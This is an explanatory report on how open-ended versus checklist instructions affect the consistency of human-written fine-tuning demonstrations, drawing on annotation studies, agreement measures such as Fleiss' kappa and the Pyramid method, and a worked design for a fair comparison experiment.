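# How consistently people write training examples under open-ended and checklist instructions

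## Demonstrations and the instructions their writers receive

A large language model that has only been pre-trained continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions like it, because its training text contains plenty of both. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers often start with example prompts paired with the kind of answers the assistant should give. A *demonstration* is an answer of this kind that a person has written for a given prompt. This report calls that person the *writer*, though papers also use "demonstrator", "labeler" or "annotator".

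Whoever pays for the answers gives writers the prompts and a document describing a good answer, which can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a manual. Some of these documents state aims and leave the rest to the writer's judgment, while others list requirements. The model will learn to imitate the answers, so it matters how similarly the document makes different people write, and whether the developer should want that similarity.

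Agreement is harder to measure for writing than for labelling. Labels can be compared by counting matches, but two people who each write a paragraph of advice will almost never produce the same paragraph, even if they agree about everything in it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that annotators in text classification assign labels to existing texts, while creating fine-tuning data takes more steps and more effort. It adds that projects with many contributors generally need guidelines and a unified format for their prompt templates.

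People no longer write all of this material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that often took training answers from older versions of its own model. Such answers are not demonstrations under the definition above.

### What training does with an answer

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training of a model to raise the probability it gives to the demonstrations. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the part of the answer up to some point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program looks up the probability of the token the writer actually put there, takes the logarithm, flips the sign, and adds up the results over the whole answer:

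L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the written answer. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. Usually only the answer's tokens count toward it. *Instruction tuning with loss over instructions* compares that practice with a variant that also counts the prompt's tokens.

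The formula does not measure whether the answer is good. Suppose half of all writers begin their reply to a certain prompt with "Yes" and the other half with "First". The average loss on that token is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of one half, and that minimum is ln 2, about 0.69. If three in four writers begin with "Yes" and the rest with "First", the minimum is about 0.56, reached when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75. The model learns the proportions in which writers choose each word, whether they differ over phrasing or over what the law is.

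The sum over tokens also gives long answers more weight. An answer of 250 tokens contributes 250 terms and one of 50 tokens contributes 50, so wordy writers influence the model more unless the developer corrects for length. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a related effect when they trained a model on people's edits of existing answers. In a substantial fraction of cases, the model returned the original unchanged. They suspected the token-level loss was the cause, because people's edits kept most of the opening tokens and copying therefore already did well on most terms of the sum.

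A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for 16 passes through the data. The models were overfitting after one pass, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations, but people's preference ratings improved with more passes. Predicting one writer's exact words is evidently different from producing answers that people like, which is a reason not to treat word-for-word agreement between writers as the goal.

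### Two ends of a scale

*Open-ended instructions* state aims or principles and leave content, length and form to the writer's judgment. *Checklist instructions* list explicit requirements, each of which a reviewer can mark as met or not met. Either kind could accompany a prompt such as this invented one from a tenant: "My landlord has kept my deposit and won't tell me why. How do I get it back?"

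The open-ended version of the instructions is one sentence: write the answer that a knowledgeable and considerate person would give. Under the checklist version, the answer must have:

- 150 to 250 words
- a direct answer first
- at least three numbered steps
- one legal caveat
- a closing summary

Given only the single sentence, one writer might ask which country the tenant lives in, because deposit rules vary from place to place. Another might draft a letter to the landlord, and a third might explain small-claims courts at length. All three could fairly claim to have followed the instructions. Under the checklist, their answers would look much more alike, but the writers would still have many decisions to make, such as whether to mention a court and which legal caveat to give. The requirements also differ in how much judgment the reviewer needs. A script can count words, but a person has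 to decide whether "you can usually get it back, but it depends" is a direct answer.

So these are the ends of a scale, and real documents lie somewhere between them.

### Instructions that projects have published

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, the 2022 model that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and the fine-tuning set had about 13,000 training prompts. Using written instructions and their own best judgment, the contractors had to infer what the user wanted, skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm.

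The excerpt of those instructions printed in the paper is mostly open-ended. Outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and the excerpt gives examples of each quality, such as using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. Labelers are to judge borderline cases by which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The excerpt sets no word count or required parts, and it ends with the instruction to "use your best judgment".

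This excerpt comes from the instructions for people rating outputs in the final evaluations, not for those writing demonstrations. The contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first in those evaluations, but while labeling the training data they had put helpfulness above both.

InstructGPT also used a kind of checklist for reviewing model outputs. Labelers filled in yes-or-no fields for each output, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up facts, or satisfied an explicit constraint in the prompt.

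None of this shows how consistently the contractors wrote. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure is for judging outputs, not writing demonstrations. Their length statistics cover 14,378 prompts and the same number of demonstrations, so each prompt has only one answer, with no second writer's answer to compare it with. Demonstrations for customers' prompts had a median length of 39 tokens and a mean of 88, with a standard deviation of 179. Much of that spread must come from the prompts, since some call for a one-word label and others for a story, but the data cannot show how much came from the writers.

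*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) includes more recent instructions, written for the writers themselves. Online workers answered 1,000 prompts, 15 each. They had to make each answer "as helpful, honest, and harmless as possible", aim for detail, spend one to two minutes on it, and look nothing up. These instructions are even more open-ended than the InstructGPT excerpt because they don't define the three adjectives or give examples of them.

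This example is unusual because the researchers wanted unreliable demonstrations and set a time limit to get them. One worker, asked to explain "random forest" (a machine-learning method), described an unmapped forest in nature. It would be unfair to blame open-ended instructions for that, since the worker had two minutes and no search engine, and an answer about trees could have met every requirement of length and layout. The researchers also included three screening questions to weed out careless work. For one of them, about what to cook with a few ingredients, they accepted any answer that met two checkable requirements, which the writers never saw: it had to contain the ingredients and at least two steps.

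*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) includes a third set of open-ended instructions, written for a study of empathy rather than for training a model. Freelancers replied to people's accounts of their troubles as a close friend would, under instructions that included the line "the length does not matter". Like the tenant instructions, these give the writer a person to imitate and let the form follow from that.

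*HelpSteer3* is near the checklist end. Wang and colleagues had more than 7,000 annotators write feedback on model answers. Each piece had to be 2 to 10 sentences and 50 to 250 words long, and to open with a set phrase that graded the answer on five levels from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The feedback was then used to fine-tune a model that writes feedback, so these are demonstrations, though of criticism rather than of answers to users. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) prints similar guidelines, with flags for invalid tasks, five-point ratings on five axes, and 10 to 50 words to justify a ranking. The feedback in *HelpSteer3* averages 438 characters with a standard deviation of 164, which is narrow compared with InstructGPT, where the standard deviation is twice the mean. This difference can't be confidently attributed to the word limits, because writing feedback on an answer is a far more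 uniform task than responding to the prompts of OpenAI's customers, and nobody ran the same task under both kinds of instructions.

Writers also learn from more than the instruction document. For *NorEval* (2025), a Norwegian benchmark, eight native speakers received detailed guidelines with examples, wrote two practice pairs of prompt and response, and got feedback before writing 25 pairs for the dataset. Instructions also change during a project. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a vendor's advice to its customers, recommends recording clarifications in a shared spreadsheet and keeping proper versions of the instructions instead of endlessly editing one file. Ouyang and colleagues also amended their instructions when parts proved confusing or inconsistent. Each clarification adds a small rule, so open-ended instructions will probably become more like a checklist over time, and two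 writers on the same project may have worked from rather different texts.

### The case for each

A checklist makes answers quick and easy to review. Someone who knows nothing about tenancy law can check most of the five requirements in under a minute, a new writer can learn them almost as fast, and reviewers can settle a dispute about a rejected answer by consulting the list. Yan, in a practitioner's post on labelling guidelines, argues that yes-or-no responses can raise both precision and throughput, and that criteria should be as objective as possible. Because that advice is about labelling, it applies more readily to reviewing answers than to writing them.

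Some matters of form also have a right answer, and for these a rule is plainly better than a principle. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) report in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* that early versions of their Polish models alternated between two conventions for e-mails. In normative Polish style, the line after "Dear Sir," starts with a lowercase letter and no comma follows the closing formula. Fewer than 100 careful examples were enough to make the models follow both rules. Pęzik and colleagues studied how demonstrations affect the model and did not compare kinds of instructions. Still, both rules would fit on a checklist, and a writer told only to use "good style" might well miss them.

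The case for principles is that users need different things. A tenant who has already sent the landlord two letters doesn't need a first step about sending a letter. A tenant who asks a quick question may want three sentences, but a writer with a checklist has to pad the answer to 150 words and add a summary. Whoever wrote the requirements had a typical prompt in mind, so they fit other prompts less well. The model may also learn the checklist's format. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) prints instructions for a model, rather than a person, that generates fine-tuning examples. The generating model must vary length, register and structure, and avoid "format templates that would teach the model to recite a fixed pattern". This instruction is a precaution rather than a result, but it describes the tenant checklist, which is a format template.

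These two arguments mostly address different questions. The first is about the resources needed to check answers, and the second is about how well answers serve their readers. Both could be right, and neither establishes that one type of instruction produces more consistent writing, partly because "consistent" can mean several things.

### Same content, same form, same quality

Suppose Anna and Ben both follow the tenant checklist, and each writes about 200 words with four numbered steps, a caveat and a summary. Anna tells the tenant to request an itemised list of deductions, set a deadline in writing, and go to a small-claims court if the landlord ignores it. Ben tells the tenant to hold back the last month's rent, which doesn't help someone who has already moved out. Their answers have nearly the same form but differ in content and quality. Carla, who follows the open-ended instructions,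 gives Anna's advice in one short, warm paragraph. Her answer may be as useful to the tenant as Anna's, but a program that compares length and layout would pair Anna's answer with Ben's.

*Content agreement* is the degree to which writers who answer the same prompt include the same information. *Style consistency* is how similar the form of the answers is across a dataset, regardless of their content. Quality is separate from both, since two writers can include the same information and both be wrong. Faulty answers (label noise) need different treatment from answers that merely differ.

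Four of the five requirements in the tenant checklist concern form, and the fifth is for a legal caveat but doesn't specify which. For Anna and Ben to include similar content, the checklist would have to name the information they need to cover, as lists of required aspects do in experiments on summary writing. If a reviewer found that 95% of answers met all five requirements, this would show that the answers look alike, but not how many of them would get the tenant's money back.

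## Setting up a fair comparison of two sets of instructions

Since none of the projects described above tried two documents on the same prompts, a developer who wants to know how much the instructions matter has to run both at once. For the two versions of the tenant instructions, the experiment would go like this:

1. Recruit and screen one pool of writers, then assign each writer at random to the one-sentence version or the checklist.
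2. Give both groups the same prompts.
3. Have several writers in each group answer every prompt.
4. Keep pay, time, training and example answers equal.
5. Some weeks later, ask some of the writers to answer a few of their prompts again, without seeing what they wrote before.

Random assignment matters because writers differ before they read any instructions. It spreads terse and chatty writers across both groups, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the instructions. On an online platform, this takes some programming. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) used a server that counted the workers in each condition and assigned each new worker at random to one of the conditions with the fewest.

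The comparison is fairer if each writer uses only one of the two documents, because someone who has written closing summaries for a week will probably keep writing them after switching documents. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, deliberately left an online experiment uncontrolled to see what would go wrong. The experiment tested whether highlighted passages help people classify documents, and 30% of the workers crossed from one condition to another. Those who moved from highlighted to plain text were more accurate than newcomers.

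Example answers are hard to keep equal between the two groups. An example with four numbered steps, a caveat and a summary in effect gives the open-ended group the checklist. The simplest solution is to show neither group any examples, or to add groups that do see them.

### An experiment with labels

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ran an experiment of nearly this design, but with yes-or-no labels instead of written answers. They distinguish two aims for a dataset. *Descriptive* annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey of beliefs. *Prescriptive* annotation asks all annotators to apply one belief, spelled out in the guidelines. They consider neither aim superior, but they criticize datasets whose creators never chose one, because these neither capture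 a variety of views nor apply one view consistently.

They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but was given only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as a post that is abusive and targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one.

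To measure agreement they used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement in a group with what chance would produce. For each post, take all possible pairs of annotators and find the share that gave the same label. Twenty annotators make 190 pairs. If 15 of them choose "hateful" and 5 don't, 105 + 10 = 115 pairs match, or 61%. Call the average of these shares over all posts A. Then find C, the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would match, by squaring each label's share of the total and adding up the squares. Kappa is

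κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

It equals 1 when everyone always agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. Suppose 80% of pairs match. If half of all labels are "hateful", C is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If only a tenth are, C is 0.82 and kappa is slightly negative, even though people still match four times out of five. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, ran into this with a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha. Several of their categories had high percentage agreement and a low alpha because nearly all the labels were the same. It is therefore worth reporting both numbers, as Röttger and colleagues did:

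| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control: short definition alone | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The difference between the descriptive and prescriptive groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The control group is the most useful for anyone writing instructions. Its question sounded like a rule, yet its members agreed with each other no more than the descriptive group, who were consulting their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. A document can sound strict and still leave nearly everything to judgment, as "Include one legal caveat" may well do. So when comparing two documents, it helps to count how many decisions each one settles, whatever its tone.

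Another difference between the prompts in the paper's appendix is that the prescriptive prompt tells annotators to disregard their personal feelings and the control prompt does not. That instruction could explain part of the gap, though it seems unlikely to account for a jump from 0.15 to 0.78. Röttger and colleagues also chose only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was an unusual amount of disagreement for their guidelines to remove.

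The more serious limit is that in a labeling task the label is the whole response, so detailed guidelines can determine it entirely. A checklist for writing determines only the parts of an answer it mentions. The kappa of 0.78 shows that detailed guidelines can make people's judgments more consistent, but it doesn't predict how much more consistent a checklist would make their writing.

A low agreement score also means different things under the two paradigms. Under the prescriptive one, it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Under the descriptive one, Röttger and colleagues argue, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well people did it. Open-ended instructions for demonstrations fit neither paradigm exactly, since the developer wants good answers, not a survey of the writers' opinions. But low agreement in the open-ended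 group still isn't in itself a failure.

### Incomplete rules and a biased answer key

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, found a similar pattern with photographs. They randomly assigned 307 people to one of three sets of instructions for judging whether building entrances were barrier-free. The "standards" version required only that wheelchair users could get in without help. The "rules" version allowed a doorstep of at most 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. An "incomplete rules" version left out the measurement and the handrail. Accuracy was 85.6% with rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with standards, so most of the gain over standards appeared only when the rules included those two details.

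One of the researchers had prepared the answer key by following the full rules, so a participant in the standards group who accepted a ramp without a handrail could lose a mark for breaking a rule she had never seen. Some of the 10.7-point gap must therefore reflect which participants had been told what the key contained. Grading both groups of tenant answers against the checklist would create the same bias. A fairer test would use a criterion that favours neither document, such as whether a tenancy lawyer thinks the advice would work.

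A fair comparison also needs to account for pay and time. In a study by Laux and colleagues, a £3 bonus for accuracy raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, and people given rules took about 15% longer per image than people given standards. If a checklist slows writers down in the same way and both groups are paid the same amount per answer, the checklist group will earn less per hour.

### Vague instructions for highlighting

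Marking the important words in a text gives people more freedom than choosing between two labels, since a 20-word review allows about a million different selections. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) used this task to compare seven sets of instructions. Workers saw either a film review labelled positive or negative, or a common-sense question with its answer, and highlighted the words that supported the label or answer. Three people annotated each of the 100 reviews and 100 questions under each set of instructions.

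Four of the seven sets were vague, with wording such as "critical for predicting" the sentiment. Two combined a vague instruction with four worked examples. The last gave a test people could apply: mark a word if removing it would make you less confident about the sentiment or answer.

On the film reviews, annotators agreed most under the removal test. Agreement was much lower under the vague instructions, even with examples. Annotators whose examples had long highlighted phrases marked 45% of the words on average, compared with 36% for those whose examples had single highlighted words. This suggests that writers may also copy patterns from example answers. But people can learn from examples how much to highlight without agreeing on which words matter.

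Unlike the vague wordings, the removal test gives people a way to decide. The equivalent change to the tenant prompt would replace "one legal caveat" with "mention any deadline after which the tenant loses the claim".

Most of these findings disappeared on the common-sense questions, where agreement was higher anyway. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the texts were shorter and people share common sense more than taste in films. A comparison of writing instructions could similarly miss a difference if every prompt has an obvious answer, because both groups will agree and the two sets of instructions will look equivalent. Some prompts should therefore leave real choices open.

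Chiang and Lee also had to hand-pick their workers. In an earlier trial with the common-sense questions, about 17% of the annotations from workers with an approval rate above 80% highlighted nothing, although the instructions included a warning that empty work would be rejected. Researchers should screen workers before randomly assigning them, because screening afterwards could remove different kinds of people from the two groups.

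### When the same writer answers twice

If Anna had written both her answer and Ben's, the two would still differ somewhat, because she might choose one caveat in March and another in May. If two answers by the same writer differ about as much as answers by two different writers, stable differences between writers explain little of the variation, and replacing or retraining some writers won't reduce it much.

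*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that annotators were inconsistent with their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and that researchers rarely report such figures. Consistency can depend on the task, though. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses, then rerated some of the pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale.

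Self-consistency may also differ between form and content. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. One reader's work on three texts proves little about writers in general, but it's a reason to compare the layout and the advice of repeated answers separately.

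When someone repeats a task, their work can change because of learning as well as inconsistency. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses repeated labels to measure learning, comparing people's work on the same texts before and after practice. A developer who wants to measure inconsistency should at least schedule the repeats at the same point in both groups' work, so that both have had equal practice.

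### A worked budget

Suppose the developer can afford 40 writers, 20 for each set of instructions, and has 60 prompts. Four writers in each group answer each prompt, which makes 240 answers per set and 480 in total, or 12 per writer. Four answers to one prompt form six pairs, so each set yields 60 × 6 = 360 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If every writer also repeats three prompts, the total rises to 600 answers, and each set gains 60 pairs of answers by the same writer to the same prompt.

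The developer could get more pairs from the same 240 answers by using fewer prompts. Thirty prompts with eight answers each would give 840 pairs, while 120 prompts with two answers each would give only 120. But with 30 prompts, the result would depend heavily on which 30 the developer picked.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which splits the variation in a set of labels into its sources, reports that certain pairs of annotators consistently agree or consistently diverge. The developer should therefore also rotate which writers are paired. Twenty writers can form 190 different pairs, so with 360 same-prompt pairs, any two writers would be paired about twice.

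The 360 pairs are not independent, because each writer's 12 answers appear in 36 of them. One unusual writer therefore affects a tenth of the data. Suppose the average overlap in content is 0.50 under the checklist and 0.44 under the open-ended instructions, and individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.09 for the difference, which appears to show clearly that the checklist produces more overlap.

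Suppose some writers are more conventional than others, so their answers overlap more with everybody's. Each writer then shifts the overlap of every pair they belong to, and we assume these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05 between writers. Since a pair contains two writers, the group average moves by twice the average shift, which gives a standard error of 2 × 0.05 / √20 ≈ 0.022 for each group. Allowing for this widens the interval to roughly −0.01 to 0.13, which includes zero. Doubling the number of writers and halving the work of each would narrow the interval, but would require training 40 more people.

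Resampling accounts for this without a formula. The developer draws 60 prompts at random from the 60, with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all, and uses the same draw for both groups. They then draw 20 writers from each group, also with replacement. They weight each same-prompt pair by the number of times its prompt came up, multiplied by the number of times each of its two writers did, and compute the difference in agreement between the groups. They repeat this procedure several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

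The interval has to allow for both new writers and new prompts, because a developer choosing instructions for a large project will have both. This means resampling the 40 writers as well as the 60 prompts. Resampling only the prompts would show whether the same writers would give the same result on other prompts, but not whether other writers would, and resampling only the writers would leave the prompts fixed.

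### Common faults

The most damaging mistake is to compare groups that weren't randomly assigned, for instance by giving the open-ended document to experienced staff and the checklist to freelancers. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated parts. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of the same task under the same guidelines, and the study attributes most of this variation to who was on the team. The range is almost as wide as the gap between Röttger's descriptive and prescriptive groups, although the coefficients aren't strictly comparable.

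Using one document this week and the other next week is a milder version of the same fault. A researcher interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (Ramírez et al., 2021) pointed out that a platform's population is slightly different even at the same hour the next day, and that some of the first day's workers come back.

If one group trains longer, the effect of that training can also be mistaken for an effect of the instructions. Ten annotators in *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) labelled three successive sets of 50 documents and discussed their disagreements after each. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. The researchers also revised the guidelines between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from practice and discussion. If a checklist group got two extra practice rounds, it would be just as unclear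 how much of its consistency came from the checklist.

The two groups may also end up working on different schedules. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 33 points lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The study was observational, and the later batches were also more spread out, so the delay itself may not have caused the difference. Giving both groups the same deadlines takes little effort and avoids the question of whether delay matters.

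Comparing two published datasets instead of running an experiment risks all of these faults at once, and readers usually can't check for them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology and found that only 18.7% reported how annotators were trained and 34.1% released their guidelines.

Their audit also reflects how normal it is to collect one answer per prompt. They treat text production as work for one annotator, so they don't expect such tasks to report agreement. This makes sense for building a training set, because a second answer to an old prompt costs as much as a first answer to a new one. However, with one answer per prompt, a developer can compare the average length of the two groups' answers or count their closing summaries, but can't tell whether two writers would have given the same tenant the same advice.

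## How far required content brings writers together

Checking whether two writers gave a tenant the same advice requires breaking their answers into single pieces of information and counting the matches. By this count, Anna's numbered steps and Carla's short paragraph match completely, while Ben's answer looks like Anna's but matches neither hers nor Carla's.

Researchers worked out how to do this for summaries of news articles, and the two experiments closest to testing checklist instructions come from that field. In both, some people wrote with a list of required content and others wrote without one. Because the participants wrote summaries rather than demonstrations, the experiments test only whether content requirements lead writers to include the same information.

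### Counting facts

Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* describes the *Pyramid method*, in which an annotator reads several summaries of the same material and picks out the parts of similar sentences that mean the same thing. Each distinct piece of information is a *summary content unit*, no bigger than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, four people summarized articles about the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused of it, though three wrote "indicted" and one wrote "accused", so that fact has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that fact has a weight of 3. When the facts are stacked by weight, they usually form a pyramid, with a few at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person included.

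The weights reflect what writers chose, not necessarily what they should have chosen. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown start from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good.

A text's Pyramid score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total it could have reached. That highest total can be calculated in two ways. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) and *Overview of TAC 2010 Summarization Track* (Owczarzak and Dang, 2010) use the best total possible for a summary of average length. In the 2008 paper's example, about a trapped submarine, a summary has three facts with weights of 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 6. The average summary has eight facts, and the eight heaviest available total 18, so the score is 0.33. Nenkova and Passonneau's original formula divides by the best total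 for three facts, which is 10, and gives 0.60. Only the average-length version penalises short texts, which matters if one set of instructions produces shorter answers than the other.

Deciding what counts as one fact takes judgment. When Nenkova and Passonneau each annotated the same four summaries, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, and the resulting scores did not differ significantly. Counting facts also appears to be more repeatable than rating quality. Owczarzak and Dang (2011), in *Overview of TAC 2011 Summarization Track*, used 417 pairs of identical summaries, produced by different versions of the same computer system, to check whether each of seven assessors gave both copies the same grade. Alpha was 0.87 to 0.98 for Pyramid scores and 0.49 to 0.95 for ratings of how well the summary met the reader's needs.

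For the tenant experiment, one annotator should mark both groups' answers to a prompt together, without knowing who used which instructions. If the annotator counted "set a 14-day deadline in writing" as one fact for one group and two for the other, that inconsistency could be mistaken for a difference in agreement. Both groups also need the same number of answers per prompt, because the share of facts that only one person mentions depends on how many people write. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 distinct facts in four 100-word summaries and about 60 in ten summaries.

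### NIST's summaries with and without a list

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected human summaries to compare with computer-written ones in a yearly evaluation at its Text Analysis Conference. For each topic, four NIST assessors each read ten news articles and wrote an initial summary of at most 100 words. They then each read ten later articles and wrote an update for someone who had read the first ten.

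In 2008 the writers received a topic title and a short description of what the reader wanted to know. NIST's *TAC 2008 Update Summary Task* (2008) told them to include all new information that met this need, but they decided which information did. The descriptions could be quite specific, which limited their choice. The one for the submarine topic covered the Russian navy's rescue efforts, help from other countries, the outcome, and the investigation afterwards.

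In 2010 NIST sorted its topics into five categories and gave the writers a list of required aspects for each. For attacks, the list was what happened, when, where, who did it, why, who was affected, the damage, and the countermeasures. NIST's *TAC 2011 Guided Summarization Task* (2011) required writers to cover every aspect the articles had information about. They could add other crucial facts, but could use their own judgment about what to drop only as a last resort. The rules about form were the same as in 2008: at most 100 words, complete sentences, and no bullet points or tables. NIST's lists therefore specify only content, whereas the tenant checklist mostly specifies form.

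NIST used lists for much the same reason a developer might use a checklist. Its *TAC 2011 Guided Summarization Task Guidelines* (2011) explain that summarizers had lacked a single standard to imitate, and that guiding the human writers would provide one.

Owczarzak and Dang (2011), in *Who wrote What Where*, compared the initial summaries from three years. Responsiveness is an assessor's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a summary meets the reader's needs:

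| | 2008, no list | 2009, no list | 2010, list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in all four summaries | 9% | 12% | 22% |
| Facts in three | 14% | 13% | 18% |
| Facts in two | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Facts in only one | 55% | 52% | 36% |
| Human Pyramid score | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Human responsiveness | 4.62 | 4.66 | 4.76 |

A Pyramid score of 0.78 doesn't mean that two writers shared 78% of their facts, because the score compares a summary with an ideal one. But the percentages in the table are enough to work out how much two writers shared on average. Take 100 distinct facts from 2010:

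1. Count the mentions. The 22 facts in all four summaries were mentioned 88 times, the 18 in three summaries 54 times, the 24 in two summaries 48 times, and the remaining 36 once each. That makes 226 mentions, or 56.5 per writer.
2. Count the matches. Four writers form six pairs. A fact that all four mention is a match for all six pairs, a fact that three mention is a match for three pairs, and a fact that two mention is a match for one. That makes 132 + 54 + 24 = 210 matches, or 35 per pair.
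3. Divide the matches per pair by the mentions per writer: 35 / 56.5 = 62%.

In general, if m people write about the same prompt and n_w facts appear in exactly w of their texts, the average overlap is

O = Σ n_w · w(w − 1) / ((m − 1) · Σ n_w · w)

The same calculation gives 44% for 2008 and 48% for 2009. A fact in one writer's summary therefore had a slightly less than even chance of appearing in a colleague's before the lists, and about a three in five chance afterwards. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. Overlap doesn't automatically change with the number of writers, unlike the share of facts that only one person mentions.

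The summaries became much more alike but only slightly more responsive. Responsiveness had almost no room to rise from 4.66 out of 5, so the small gain doesn't show that agreement did nothing for quality. Still, agreement and responsiveness are different measures. In 2008, the writer with the second-highest average responsiveness ranked sixth of eight on Pyramid score. Across all eight writers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, which is not statistically significant with so few people.

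Individual writers also still differed with the lists. The eight writers' Pyramid scores, averaged over initial and update summaries, ranged from 0.51 to 0.81 in 2008 and from 0.61 to 0.82 in 2010.

### Requirements with one right answer

Agreement in 2010 varied considerably between categories. The overlap column applies the formula above to Owczarzak and Dang's counts of facts in the initial summaries:

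| Category | Required aspects | Pairwise overlap, 2010 | Pyramid score, 2010 | Pyramid score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 72% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Accidents and disasters | 7 | 64% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Health and safety | 5 | 59% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Endangered resources | 4 | 59% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Trials and investigations | 6 | 57% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Summaries written from the two longest lists agreed the most, but length doesn't fully explain this, because trials had the lowest overlap in 2010 despite having six required aspects. Owczarzak and Dang point instead to whether an aspect has a single answer in the articles. In summaries of accidents, facts about when the accident happened had an average weight of 3.6 out of a possible 4, so nearly everyone included the same ones. Facts about the damage averaged 1.8. Countermeasures were on four of the five lists and averaged between 2.0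 and 2.3, because articles about a disaster or an endangered species describe many of them and each writer had to pick a few.

In the tenant's case, asking for a legal caveat is like asking for countermeasures, and asking for the claim deadline is like asking when the accident happened.

Writers could also add facts that fitted none of the required aspects. These facts had an average weight of between 1.1 and 1.7, where 1 means that nobody else included the fact. Requirements seem to create agreement only on the required content, though the other facts may have been minor ones that few people would have chosen under any instructions.

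The update summaries support the same explanation. Their overlap was 41% in 2008, 39% in 2009 and 48% in 2010, so it rose with the lists, but less than for the initial summaries. An update must not repeat what the first ten articles reported, and those articles had usually given the time and place already. In updates about attacks, the number of distinct facts about countermeasures rose from 4.3 to 10.3 per topic. Trials were the exception. Their updates had nearly the same Pyramid score as their initial summaries, because pleas and sentences come late in the story and are definite.

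A conversation with an assistant may work similarly. If the first answer has already told the tenant about the deadline, the second will have to cover matters on which writers differ more, and a checklist designed for first answers will be less useful there.

### What else changed in 2010

NIST introduced the lists and the five categories in the same year, and no group wrote about the 2010 topics without a list. Attacks and accidents follow a predictable course, so people might have agreed more about them even without a list. Owczarzak and Dang attribute the greater similarity partly to the choice of topics and partly to the lists.

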